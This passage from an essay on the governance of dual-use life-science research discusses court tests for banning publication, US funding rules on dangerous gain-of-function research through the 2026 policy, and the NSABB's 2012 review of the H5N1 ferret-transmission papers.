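Before granting the injunction, Warren offered the parties mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, chaired by a lawyer or retired judge, but they didn't accept. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement and warned that recombinant DNA might one day raise the same conflict.

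The secret came out anyway, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that also disclosed the secret, and the government dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The Progressive ran the article as its cover story in November, six months later than planned.

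The case is good evidence that a judge who fears a catastrophe might forbid publication without being nearly certain that it would cause one. Because no higher court decided whether Warren was right, the case is weak authority for the view that the Constitution allows this.

### A paper that someone might misuse in ten years

The hypothetical paper discussed earlier would save 100 lives and add a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 10 million people. Suppose any attack would come in about ten years, and nobody knows who might carry it out. The author insists on publishing, and the government goes to court to stop it.

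| Test | How near must the harm be? | How likely must it be? | Does the government win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and present danger (1919) | Present | Not specified | No, if "present" means soon |
| Gravity discounted by improbability (1951) | No minimum | Less likely if the harm is graver | Probably, if the judge accepts the figures |
| Incitement (1969) | Imminent | Likely | No |
| Pentagon Papers opinions (1971) | Immediate | Certain or nearly so | No |

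The government has much chance of winning only under Hand's formula. Publication would cause 1,000 expected deaths and save 100 lives, so the government should win unless the judge thinks the damage to free speech is worse than a net loss of 900 lives. If the information is mostly public already, the expected deaths fall to 50, fewer than the 100 lives saved, and the government loses.

The ten-year gap matters only if it changes the probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a new vaccine makes the paper harmless. The chance that the danger lasts ten years is then $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, which reduces the expected deaths to about 350. If the attack were thirty years away, there would be only about 42 expected deaths, and the government would lose. (Waiting can also increase the danger, since better equipment may make an attack easier.)

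Even Hand's formula may not apply to the paper. In *Dennis*, the jury had found that the defendants meant to overthrow the government as soon as circumstances allowed. Here the scientist wants to prevent disease, and the attacker is only a possible reader. Applying the formula would let the government censor the scientist because of the intentions of someone it can't identify.

The incitement test also fits technical research poorly. Judges protect advocacy partly because, as Vinson put it, "speech can rebut speech", but nobody can argue a reader out of knowing a technical fact. Suppose officials had proof that a particular group lacked only one detail, would find it in the paper, and would attack within days. The incitement test would still protect the author, who isn't urging anyone to attack, and that would be the wrong result. Stewart's test handles this case much better, because the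 harm would be immediate and close to certain.

Requiring near-certainty means that a government can never ban publication over a speculative harm, and almost never over an unknown person's misuse. If the invented figures were right, this requirement would be a serious mistake. But a real judge would get the figures from officials who might face blame for an attack, and would have little means of checking them. Warren's shift from "could" to "will" suggests how easily the estimated likelihood of harm can grow. This is a good reason to keep a strict minimum for bans on publication, provided the government has other ways to deal with the worst research earlier.

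The NSABB asked two journals to redact their bird-flu papers. In *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, Kraemer and Gostin (2012) found that this request was constitutional, but that forcing the journals to comply would usually be an unlawful prior restraint unless the state had a compelling interest. For sensitive but unclassified information, they would ask whether there is a genuine security risk and whether the restraint is the least restrictive option. Neither condition requires the harm to be imminent, so this approach might allow a narrow redaction where Stewart's test would not.

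### Banning the experiment instead

A government could try to avoid these problems by banning the research itself, since courts usually give conduct less protection than speech. In *Science as Speech*, Ram (2017) argues that this would make free speech much less valuable, because a state that can stop people from discovering something has no need to stop them from publishing it. Ram proposes adapting a test from a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. A restriction on research would have to fall within the government's powers, serve an important interest, have a purpose other than suppressing knowledge, and restrict no more than that purpose requires.

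Preventing bioterrorism is clearly an important interest, but Ram thinks a ban on infectious-disease research based on fear of misuse would be unconstitutional, because its purpose would be to stop people from learning something. A rule that such research must take place in a secure laboratory would probably be constitutional. If Ram is right, a government could regulate an experiment fairly freely to keep a virus from escaping, but could hardly ever ban the same experiment to keep someone from misusing the results.

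Ram allows two exceptions. A danger could be grave enough to justify forbidding publication, but it would then also justify stopping the research. A ban might also be justified for knowledge that had only harmful uses, though Ram expects few findings about infectious disease to be of that kind.

The proposal depends heavily on motive, which officials can disguise. For example, a legislator who fears terrorists can claim to be worried about leaks. Ram concedes that identifying a law's purpose isn't straightforward, but notes that courts already do it in other areas. Ram also argues that a ban would achieve little because scientists abroad could do the same work. That is often true, but a ban that delayed an attacker for several years might still be worthwhile, as Warren said of the hydrogen bomb.

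### Secrecy and money

The government has much more control over information that it owns or pays for. Kraemer and Gostin regard properly classified research as the clearest case in which it may restrict publication. The government also needs less evidence of harm in this case. Under the executive order on classification that President Obama issued in 2009, officials need only reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security. But classification mostly applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons data are an exception because the law treats them as "born classified" even if a private person develops them, but there is no equivalent rule for biology.

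In 1985, President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) made classification the main way to control federally funded science. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* quotes the directive's central rule, that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control, the funding agency should classify the work, preferably before awarding the grant. If the work is not classified, the agency may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it unless a statute provides for the restriction.

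NSDD-189, which was still federal policy in 2006 according to the Congressional Research Service, protects scientists from vague categories such as "sensitive but unclassified". But it doesn't specify how likely harm must be before security "requires" control, and a decision made before a project starts can't account for unexpected results. The Australian mousepox researchers, for example, had not set out to defeat a vaccine. Agencies must also review existing grants periodically, but classifying a project halfway through could leave a university with research that many of its staff aren't allowed to see.

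The government can also restrict research through its funding. Ram thinks its decisions not to fund risky research are probably constitutional, and current US rules on dangerous pathogen research rely mainly on this power over funding. It is less clear whether an agency can fund a project on condition that it reviews the unclassified results before publication, and Kraemer and Gostin think such a condition is arguably unconstitutional. A scientist who is refused a grant can look for money elsewhere and publish freely, but an agency that attaches this condition uses the grant to control what the scientist says. In 1991 a federal court in Washington struck down a clause of this kind in an NIH contract with Stanford University for research on an artificial heart device.

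A university that agrees to a security review may also need an export licence to share its results with foreigners. American export controls exempt fundamental research only if the results are not subject to government review before publication.

In *Dangerous Minds*, Vanzant thinks voluntary review is too weak, because an author who disagrees with the reviewers can post the paper online. Vanzant considers a law modelled on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the US Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret for up to a year at a time. A biologist would have to submit a paper to an agency, which could delay publication while officials prepared countermeasures. But inventors accept secrecy orders in return for the chance of a patent, while a biologist would get nothing. Vanzant doubts that Congress has the power to pass such a law, and expects courts to reject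 indefinite orders even if it does.

### The Dutch export licence

The Netherlands came closer to such a system during the bird-flu dispute. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam wanted to publish its paper in *Science*, an American journal. The Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript abroad would count as exporting controlled technology under European Union rules against the spread of weapons. Fouchier applied for an export licence under protest in April 2012 and received it within days, and the paper appeared that June.

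The medical center went to court anyway, arguing that it had never needed a licence. The EU rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It interpreted both exemptions narrowly because of the danger of biological weapons, and found that the research had a practical aim and had produced something new. An appeal court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish such work.

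American courts would probably treat a compulsory licence to publish as a prior restraint, and the government would have to prove its case before it could stop the author. The Dutch government needed to show only that the manuscript contained a controlled kind of information. The likelihood of misuse mattered only when officials decided whether to grant the licence. Under such a system, the possibility of misuse is enough to make a scientist ask for permission, but not necessarily enough for the government to refuse it.

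## What likelihood of harm do research funders' rules require?

Nobody has a right to a research grant, so a funder can turn down dangerous work on much weaker evidence than a government needs to stop a publication in court. The wording of the American rules goes back to 2007, when the NSABB defined dual-use research of concern. The definition covers research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others "could" directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment, among other things (quoted in Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). "Reasonably anticipated" and "could" are very different standards of likelihood, and later American policies have mixed them in much the same way.

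The United States Government (2024) revised the definition in a May 2024 policy. A result now had to be usable for harm "with no, or only minor, modification", and the threat had to be "significant". The first change limits how much work an attacker would still have to do and the second sets a minimum for how bad the harm would be, but neither concerns how likely an attack is.

The 2024 policy also defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the relevant science would generally expect it "to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They didn't need to be confident that it would happen, but outcomes they considered "technically possible, but highly unlikely" didn't count. The policy gave no number, so one expert might set the threshold at 1% and another at 10%.

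Some researchers had objected to the phrase, saying that nobody can know a new pathogen's properties in advance, or the experiment would be unnecessary. Epstein replies that a rule about whether to do an experiment has to rely on a forecast, and that the only alternative is to "unreasonably anticipate" the result. That seems right, because scientists who apply for a grant already predict that their work will probably produce something useful, and they can use the same knowledge to predict whether it will produce something dangerous.

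### A likely result and a possible misuse

The 2024 definition sets a minimum likelihood only for a dangerous result, the first of the four steps from an experiment to a successful attack. For the other three steps, it requires only that somebody could misuse the result without much further work.

Two invented projects show what this leaves out. The first has a 30% chance of a dangerous result, which would then have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The second has only a 0.1% chance of a dangerous result, but that result would have a 1% chance of leading to an attack that kills 10 million. The expected deaths are

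$$0.3 \times 10^{-6} \times 1{,}000 = 0.0003 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.001 \times 0.01 \times 10^{7} = 100.$$

The first project meets the definition if a threat to 1,000 people counts as "significant". The second project's expected harm is more than 300,000 times greater, but it probably doesn't meet the definition, because experts would call its dangerous result highly unlikely.

There are still two good reasons for this design. First, biologists can judge what an experiment is likely to produce but know little about who might want to misuse it, so the rule requires a forecast they can make. Second, under the 2024 policy, meeting the definition led to oversight and a plan to reduce the risk, but not automatically to a refusal of funding. "Could" is much harder to defend as a standard for refusing funding.

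### The condition that disappeared

The US government's 2012 policy on DURC covered 15 dangerous agents and seven kinds of experimental result, so it applied to the bird-flu work. But it held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as research with much smaller dangers. The US health department therefore added extra conditions for certain bird-flu experiments from 2013, and for any work reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential from 2017.

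In 2013, the condition that Epstein considers most important was that the virus could evolve naturally. In 2016 the NSABB recommended that reviewers have scientific evidence for this. The 2017 version required the pathogen to be "a credible source of a potential future human pandemic", which is slightly broader because a future pandemic might not have a natural origin. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle because it stops scientists from building pathogens they have simply dreamed up.

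If a pathogen would almost certainly never arise outside the laboratory, an experiment that creates it adds a danger, and learning to defend against it protects people mainly from the research itself.

The 2024 policy dropped the No Blue Sky principle but kept nearly all the other conditions, including that the benefits must justify the risks and that no safer method would answer the question equally well. Epstein finds the omission difficult to explain, and worries that researchers can now argue that basic knowledge from such an experiment might some day prove useful enough to justify the risk of causing a pandemic. In Hansson's terms, that is a positive mere possibility argument. The "reasonably anticipated" test requires evidence that the danger is more than a bare possibility, but without the No Blue Sky principle, the policy no longer requires something similar for the benefit.

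The principle is hard to apply because reviewers have to predict what nature might produce. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discerning dangerous gain of function* that scientists can't currently tell from a pathogen's genome whether it could cause a human pandemic. So reviewers would often have been guessing. They could still have ruled out the most far-fetched cases, which was the principle's only purpose.

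Epstein accepts that funders shouldn't hold basic research in general to a strict comparison of risks and benefits, because its benefits often can't be foreseen. Usually only the money and effort spent on it are at stake. But when the risk is a pandemic, Epstein thinks scientists should have to name specific benefits.

It is hard to tell how much this wording mattered in practice. Between 2017 and 2024 the health department reviewed four proposals under the pandemic rules. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, and turned down the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered said their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens, though several may have worked at the same institution. Either the respondents thought the rules covered far more than they did, or most of the relevant research never reached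 the reviewers. Epstein finds neither explanation very reassuring. A precise threshold does little good if scientists and grant officers don't recognise the projects it applies to.

### An executive order and a pause

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. As Godbold and colleagues describe it, the order covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research sought one of seven outcomes and posed a risk of significant societal consequences. The seven outcomes came from the 2012 policy on DURC, but that policy had applied them to only 15 agents, and to scientists used to this kind of assessment.

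Some specialists quoted in *Science* that month thought the order was so vague and broad that it could stop studies with little risk and large potential benefits. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of this research, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

In a June notice quoted by the University of Maine, the NIH told grant holders that it would terminate funding for existing dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend funding for all other existing research of this kind at least until the new policy was in force. Grant holders also had to check their own projects. Both scientists and the NIH's policy office reportedly had trouble applying the criteria uniformly. Godbold and colleagues think this uncertainty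 probably made scientists hesitate to propose important work on how pathogens spread and cause disease.

The White House then missed its deadline for the new policy. A former contractor named Nickels, who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

### Two tiers

The United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 rules with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July and released on 28 July. The policy no longer relies on a list of pathogens and applies to research with any biological agent if the work might lead to one of seven outcomes. In brief, these are making the agent more harmful (which includes creating mirror organisms), weakening immunity or vaccines, defeating treatments or detection, helping the agent survive or spread, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making hosts more susceptible,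 and bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent.

Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, which the policy defines as work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. Work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes, with the same possible consequences, is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it only after an independent review. The policy mostly exempts purely computational work.

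| Rule | How likely must the dangerous result be? | How likely must serious harm be? | What happens to the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DURC (2007 definition) | Reasonably anticipated, with no further explanation | Others "could" directly misapply the result | The board recommended a review |
| DURC (2024 policy) | Non-trivial likelihood | Someone "could" misapply the result with little or no modification | Oversight and measures to reduce the risk |
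| Enhanced pandemic pathogens (2024 policy) | Non-trivial likelihood | The pathogen "may" pose a significant threat | Higher-level review, and the benefits must justify the risks |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research (2026 policy) | Sought, achieved, or a "substantial risk" | The work "could" have serious consequences | No federal funding |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research (2026 policy) | "Could potentially" result | The work "could" have serious consequences | Funding only after independent review |

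The distinction between a "substantial risk" and a mere potential matters most, because it determines whether research is refused or reviewed. But the policy doesn't define "substantial risk". A 2% chance of making a virus spread more easily may not be substantial if "risk" means only probability. But most risk analysts use the word to mean probability combined with severity, and in that sense 2% may be more than enough for a virus that could kill millions.

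The rules set no minimum probability for work that "seeks" a listed outcome. A team that tries to make a virus more transmissible can't get funding even if it will almost certainly fail, but a team with the same small chance of making a virus more transmissible by accident might get funding. This makes some sense because people who are trying to achieve something tend to keep going until they succeed.

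### What does "could potentially" mean?

The two sentences of the 2024 likelihood test reappear almost word for word in the new policy as the definition of "has the potential". An outcome counts if experts would generally expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, and doesn't count if they consider it possible but highly unlikely. The second tier, however, covers work that "could potentially result in" a listed outcome, and the definitions only repeat those words without explaining them.

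There is a reasonable argument that the test applies anyway. The phrases are close, the tier is called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and it is hard to see why anyone would have kept the definition if it didn't govern the tier where the question of potential arises. One passage also requires institutions to set up a review committee if their research "has the potential for" dangerous gain-of-function. Since these committees assess second-tier projects, the passage seems to treat the two phrases as equivalent. (A later passage weakens this argument by requiring a committee at every institution that receives federal money for the life sciences.)

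On the other hand, officials defined one phrase but used another, "could potentially", in the definition of potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. A sentence about existing grants combines the two. Scientists should stop work if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". If the phrases mean the same thing, the test is a non-trivial likelihood of a non-trivial likelihood. If "could potentially" covers anything possible, the test is a non-trivial likelihood of a bare possibility, which almost all work on microbes would meet.

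The two readings would give reviewers very different amounts of work. Suppose a country has 1,000 projects on infectious agents. None of them is aimed at a listed outcome, but nobody can rule out serious consequences from any of them. Ten have at least a 20% chance of a listed outcome, 40 have a chance between 1% and 20%, and 950 have a smaller chance that isn't zero. If reviewers treat 20% as substantial and 1% as non-trivial, ten projects lose their funding on either reading. Another 40 need independent review if the 2024 test governs the second tier, and another 990 need it if the test doesn't.

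The narrower reading is better, because a tier that includes nearly everything doesn't help anyone find the dangerous work. Agencies could adopt it by stating in their guidance that "could potentially" means the same as "has the potential". Until they do, a cautious university lawyer has good reason to assume the wider reading.

### Consequences that need only be possible

Both tiers require only that the work "could" have "significant negative societal consequences". The 2007 and 2024 definitions of DURC specified misuse, but the new phrase covers both accidents and misuse. The policy mentions misuse only indirectly, for instance by listing an "information hazard" (information that could enable harm) among the possible effects.

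The policy covers consequences that are less than catastrophic, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses for an important farm product. So an experiment can lose its funding because it has a substantial risk of producing a crop disease that somebody might conceivably release, even if nobody has estimated how likely a release is.

For pathogens that could start a pandemic, the risk of accidents makes up for much of the missing evidence about misuse. Gryphon's estimates suggest that even a small annual chance of a virus escaping by accident could amount to many expected deaths. An official could therefore refuse to fund the most dangerous work without taking a view on the risk of terrorism. That argument doesn't extend to research where an accident would do limited damage and the main fear is misuse. For such work, the ban relies on the research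 being likely to produce a certain result, but the harm from that result is speculative.

The policy is also unclear about whether a project's benefits can exempt it from the prohibited tier. Its opening paragraph says that the benefits of some research don't outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition says that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that readers should weigh this benefit against the possible consequences. Suppose a vaccine project has a substantial risk of a listed outcome. If the footnote is part of the test, a large enough benefit could take the project out of the prohibited tier. If the footnote only explains why the tier exists, the project can't receive federal money, however many lives it might save. The policy also says it doesn't prohibit developing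 "essential medical products", which favours the first reading but leaves open which products are essential.

The No Blue Sky principle was not reinstated. This makes no difference for prohibited work, but the principle would still have been useful in the second tier, because a reviewer could have asked whether people had any reason to prepare for the possible pathogen.

### Review and penalties

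Before applying for federal money, a lead scientist has to state in writing whether the project falls into either tier. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution compare its risks and benefits. If an agency then considers funding it, they prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A single national board reviews both documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It can do this in 30 days in a public health emergency or when the research is critical to national security.

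The board's main task is to make sure that the work doesn't belong in the prohibited tier, which is narrower than judging whether a project's risks are worth taking. The plan has to include changes to the experiment that "ensure" no dangerous gain-of-function research will take place, but nobody can guarantee the result of an experiment. The policy also defines the plan as "not a plan on how to allow" either dangerous or potential dangerous gain-of-function research, although the board's job is to consider the second kind. Taken literally, this definition would require a scientist to redesign a project until it is in neither tier.

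Results can also move a project from one tier to another. If at any point the work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours. This is a sensible precaution against surprises like the mousepox result.

Scientists who fail to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result may lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies may treat a scientist's violation as the employer's too. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This is the language of the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtained it by false statements.

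Penalties like these change the threshold that scientists use. A review takes about three months, the longest exclusion lasts 60 months, and nobody faces a penalty for sending the board too many projects. A scientist who cares only about lost time should therefore ask for a review whenever the chance of otherwise receiving the full penalty is above 3/60, or one in twenty. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their projects fall into neither tier. If it audits a quarter, a scientist who sees a 20% chance that an auditor would disagree and impose the full penalty reaches the one-in-twenty threshold. The definitions are so unclear that many scientists might see that much risk, and some will choose a safer subject instead.

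The policy doesn't ban private research, because that would take new legislation, but institutions with federal life-science funding must report research funded by others if it falls in either tier. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding.

### Advice to journals

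The policy's language on publication is much weaker. Journals "should consider" establishing review procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" examining such manuscripts more strictly than in ordinary peer review. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and whether their institution reviewed the work. The policy doesn't specify how likely misuse must be before an editor asks for changes or rejects a paper, so editors have roughly the same guidance on this as they had in 2003.

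Funding conditions could have more effect on what scientists publish. A risk-reduction plan, which scientists must accept as a condition of their grants, can include telling journals about the work before submitting a manuscript and other ways of managing information. Telling an editor about a project is a mild requirement, but a plan that let officials control unclassified results would raise the constitutional problem that Kraemer and Gostin identified.

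### Reactions

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the NIH welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition of research that can "significantly endanger American lives". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) replied the next day that it supported robust oversight but found the difference between the two tiers "ambiguous as written". It warned that broad definitions and a high penalty would stop research the country needs to deal with outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research".

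Lipsitch's view is more telling than that of a microbiologists' society, which has an obvious interest in microbiology. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that hegave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the earlier rules, though he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects. He was much less sure about its replacement. In a report by *Science*, excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he said that the ways agencies might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

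Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, went further in the same report. She thought the policy was intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious diseases. The policy's text doesn't show such an intention, and it repeatedly calls life-science research necessary. But the unclear tiers and five-year exclusions together make a chill quite likely, even if nobody intended one.

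Lipsitch's worry about permissiveness deserves as much attention as the worry about lost research. A grant officer who takes "substantial" to mean more likely than not could let through a project with a 30% chance of making a pathogen much more dangerous, if nobody intended that result and the board agreed. Under the 2024 policy, the same project would clearly have met the likelihood test, and officials would have had to decide whether its benefits justified the risk.

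### Rules outside the United States

The World Health Organization's 2022 framework for responsible research in the life sciences is non-binding guidance that governments and institutions can adapt. It leaves each country to decide how much risk to accept.

The Dutch export rules that applied to Fouchier's bird-flu paper are binding, but they regulate the transfer of information, not funding. If "could potentially" covers anything possible, the second American tier resembles the Dutch licence, because a scientist would need permission whenever harm was possible and the board would consider its likelihood afterwards. This system is tolerable if permission comes as quickly as Fouchier's licence did, but the American board normally has 90 days to decide.

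### Research still on hold

The new policy did not immediately lift the research suspensions that the NIH had imposed in 2025. The NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, that all projects flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research would remain paused until it had set its own requirements. The pause ends only when agencies have issued their guidance and the national board is in place. Cobb (2026) gave biologists the same account in August in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. The NIH also published a separate draft policy on laboratory safety that month, with comments due by 19 October.

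Agencies had until 18 October 2026, counting from 20 July, to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their committees. The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days for their guidance instead of 120, which would move that deadline to January too. A project suspended in June 2025 could therefore wait 19 months without anyone deciding whether it was dangerous.

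A delay is easiest to justify when specialists use it to find out whether a fear is well founded. The government spent most of this pause writing rules, and set no fixed end date for it. Some of the suspended work may be too dangerous to resume, but the government could have learned that sooner by reviewing each project under the 2024 criteria while it drafted new ones.

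## Can reviewers tell likely misuse from merely possible misuse?

Break-even probabilities, court tests and funding rules all depend on someone's estimate of how likely a danger is, but the public rarely sees how reviewers make these estimates. The main exception is the NSABB's review of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The board considered the same research twice within five months and changed its advice.

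### Two papers about bird flu

H5N1 is highly contagious among birds but rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads from person to person. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), an analysis for Congress, reports that the World Health Organization had confirmed 604 human cases by May 2012, 357 of them fatal. That is a fatality rate of 59%, though the true rate may be lower because people with mild infections may never see a doctor. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between humans. If it couldn't, governments could spend their money on other threats.

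The NIH funded two teams to investigate, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the other by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam. Each team produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people. Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier his to *Science*. The US government asked the NSABB for advice.

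In late 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It then recommended redacted versions by a split vote, as its acting chair told the Senate (Keim (2012), in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*). These versions would have reported that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals but omitted the details needed to repeat the work, which only people with a legitimate need would have received.

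*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board worried mainly about misuse, and secondarily about accidents in other laboratories that repeated the work. Keim said the board had found the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". That describes how bad an attack could be, but the board published no figure for how likely one was.

The journals did not have to follow this advice, but they agreed to wait. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reported that *Science* wanted a written plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause was still in effect in July.

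### What changed by March

In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The two teams presented new data at that meeting, so the NIH asked them for revised papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

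The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supports unrestricted communication unless people could directly misuse the information to pose "a significant and near-term risk", or the risks are so great that no benefit could justify them. "Near-term" limits how far in the future the harm may be, as the courts' requirement of imminence does, but the test the board used sets no minimum probability.

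Much of the new evidence was about whether the work had produced a dangerous result at all, the first step from research to harm. Kawaoka's virus hadn't killed the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier reported that his virus was less transmissible than seasonal flu and caused milder disease. The majority concluded that neither paper seemed to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared as dangerous as the natural strain it came from.

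This split is discouraging because biologists should be better at judging a scientific result than at assessing terrorists. The members had read the same paper and questioned its author in person, but still disagreed about what he had made.

Thomas Inglesby, who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, was not much reassured by the ferret results. He told the Senate in *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD* (2012) that a virus that spreads in a new host will evolve, and that nobody can predict how deadly it will become. Seasonal flu infects a billion people or more every year. If an engineered virus infected a billion people and killed 60% of them, 600 million would die. If it were a hundred times less lethal, 6 million would die. If publishing the paper would save 1,000 lives, the break-even probability of misuse is 1 in 600,000 for the deadlier virus and 1 in 6,000 for the milder one. The ferret data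 could therefore change the threshold a lot, but the board still needed to know whether the chance of misuse was above or below it.

The board's main evidence about attackers came from a classified briefing by intelligence and counter-terrorism officials. Keim testified that the briefing left many members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse. They were right to consider marginal risk, but the public can't examine the reasons for their judgement.

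Even people who were in the room disagreed about how good the briefing was. In a leaked letter, the dissenting member Michael Osterholm called it "incomplete" and "useless". He complained that it left out irresponsible scientists who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories, and eco-terrorists who might release such a virus among pigs. Amy Patterson of the NIH replied that many members had told her it was "thorough and helpful". The two sides of the dispute are in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) and CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). (Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News.)

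Osterholm also thought the NIH had planned the meeting in a way that favoured publication, though he didn't suggest a sinister motive. He said the outside experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so the decision would affect them. Patterson answered that Osterholm hadn't commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, and that the board's own members were impartial experts. Her first point is fair, but neither point removes the outside experts' conflict of interest.

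### What the votes don't reveal

By March 2012, officials had in effect ruled out redaction, so board members had to choose between full publication and none, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. A member who preferred redaction to full publication, and full publication to none, would have voted for redaction in 2011 and for publication in 2012 without changing any estimate of the risk. The change in votes is therefore not enough to show that the new evidence persuaded most of the board that misuse was unlikely.

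Gottron and Shea note that the board didn't say how much weight it gave each consideration. The board had also considered how secrecy would affect international relations, and whether the teams had worked safely, which has little to do with misuse. Keim thought the split vote showed that the board still saw "great potential for misuse" in experiments of this kind.

One limited restriction remained. The board advised Fouchier not to add any information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air, because such information could "conceivably" be misused. That reason comes close to relying on mere possibility, but the harm would have been severe, and readers lost little because the information wasn't in the paper.

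The health secretary and the NIH's director accepted the board's advice in April. Collins (2012) said in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the revised papers would help flu surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. *Nature* commissioned an independent assessment, which favoured full publication, and published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, once he had his Dutch export licence.

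### Was redaction the right idea?

The case for redaction was that the warning and the danger were in different parts of the papers. Health officials needed to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, while an attacker would need to know how. Publishing only the conclusion would give the public most of the benefit and an attacker little of the help. (It would still tell an attacker that the goal was achievable, which redaction can't prevent.)

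The majority in March also thought that the details might help health workers recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and decide which vaccines to stockpile. Inglesby doubted this. Countries had sent only 160 partial gene sequences from H5N1 viruses to the main public database in the previous year, and analysis could take months or years. Farmers were supposed to cull an infected flock whatever the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccine makers didn't need the results either. If Inglesby was right, withholding the details would have done little harm in 2012. But better surveillance would make the details more useful, so his argument supports delaying publication more than keeping the details secret permanently.

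Redaction failed mainly because nobody could find a way to share the details with the right people. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed for this and that no agency was willing to take it on.

The law was another obstacle. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that NSDD-189 left only export controls between open publication and classification. Classification was impractical because the teams had already done the work in unclassified laboratories. Export controls might have provided a legal basis for redaction, but people also cited them as an obstacle to sending the details to approved scientists abroad, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012).

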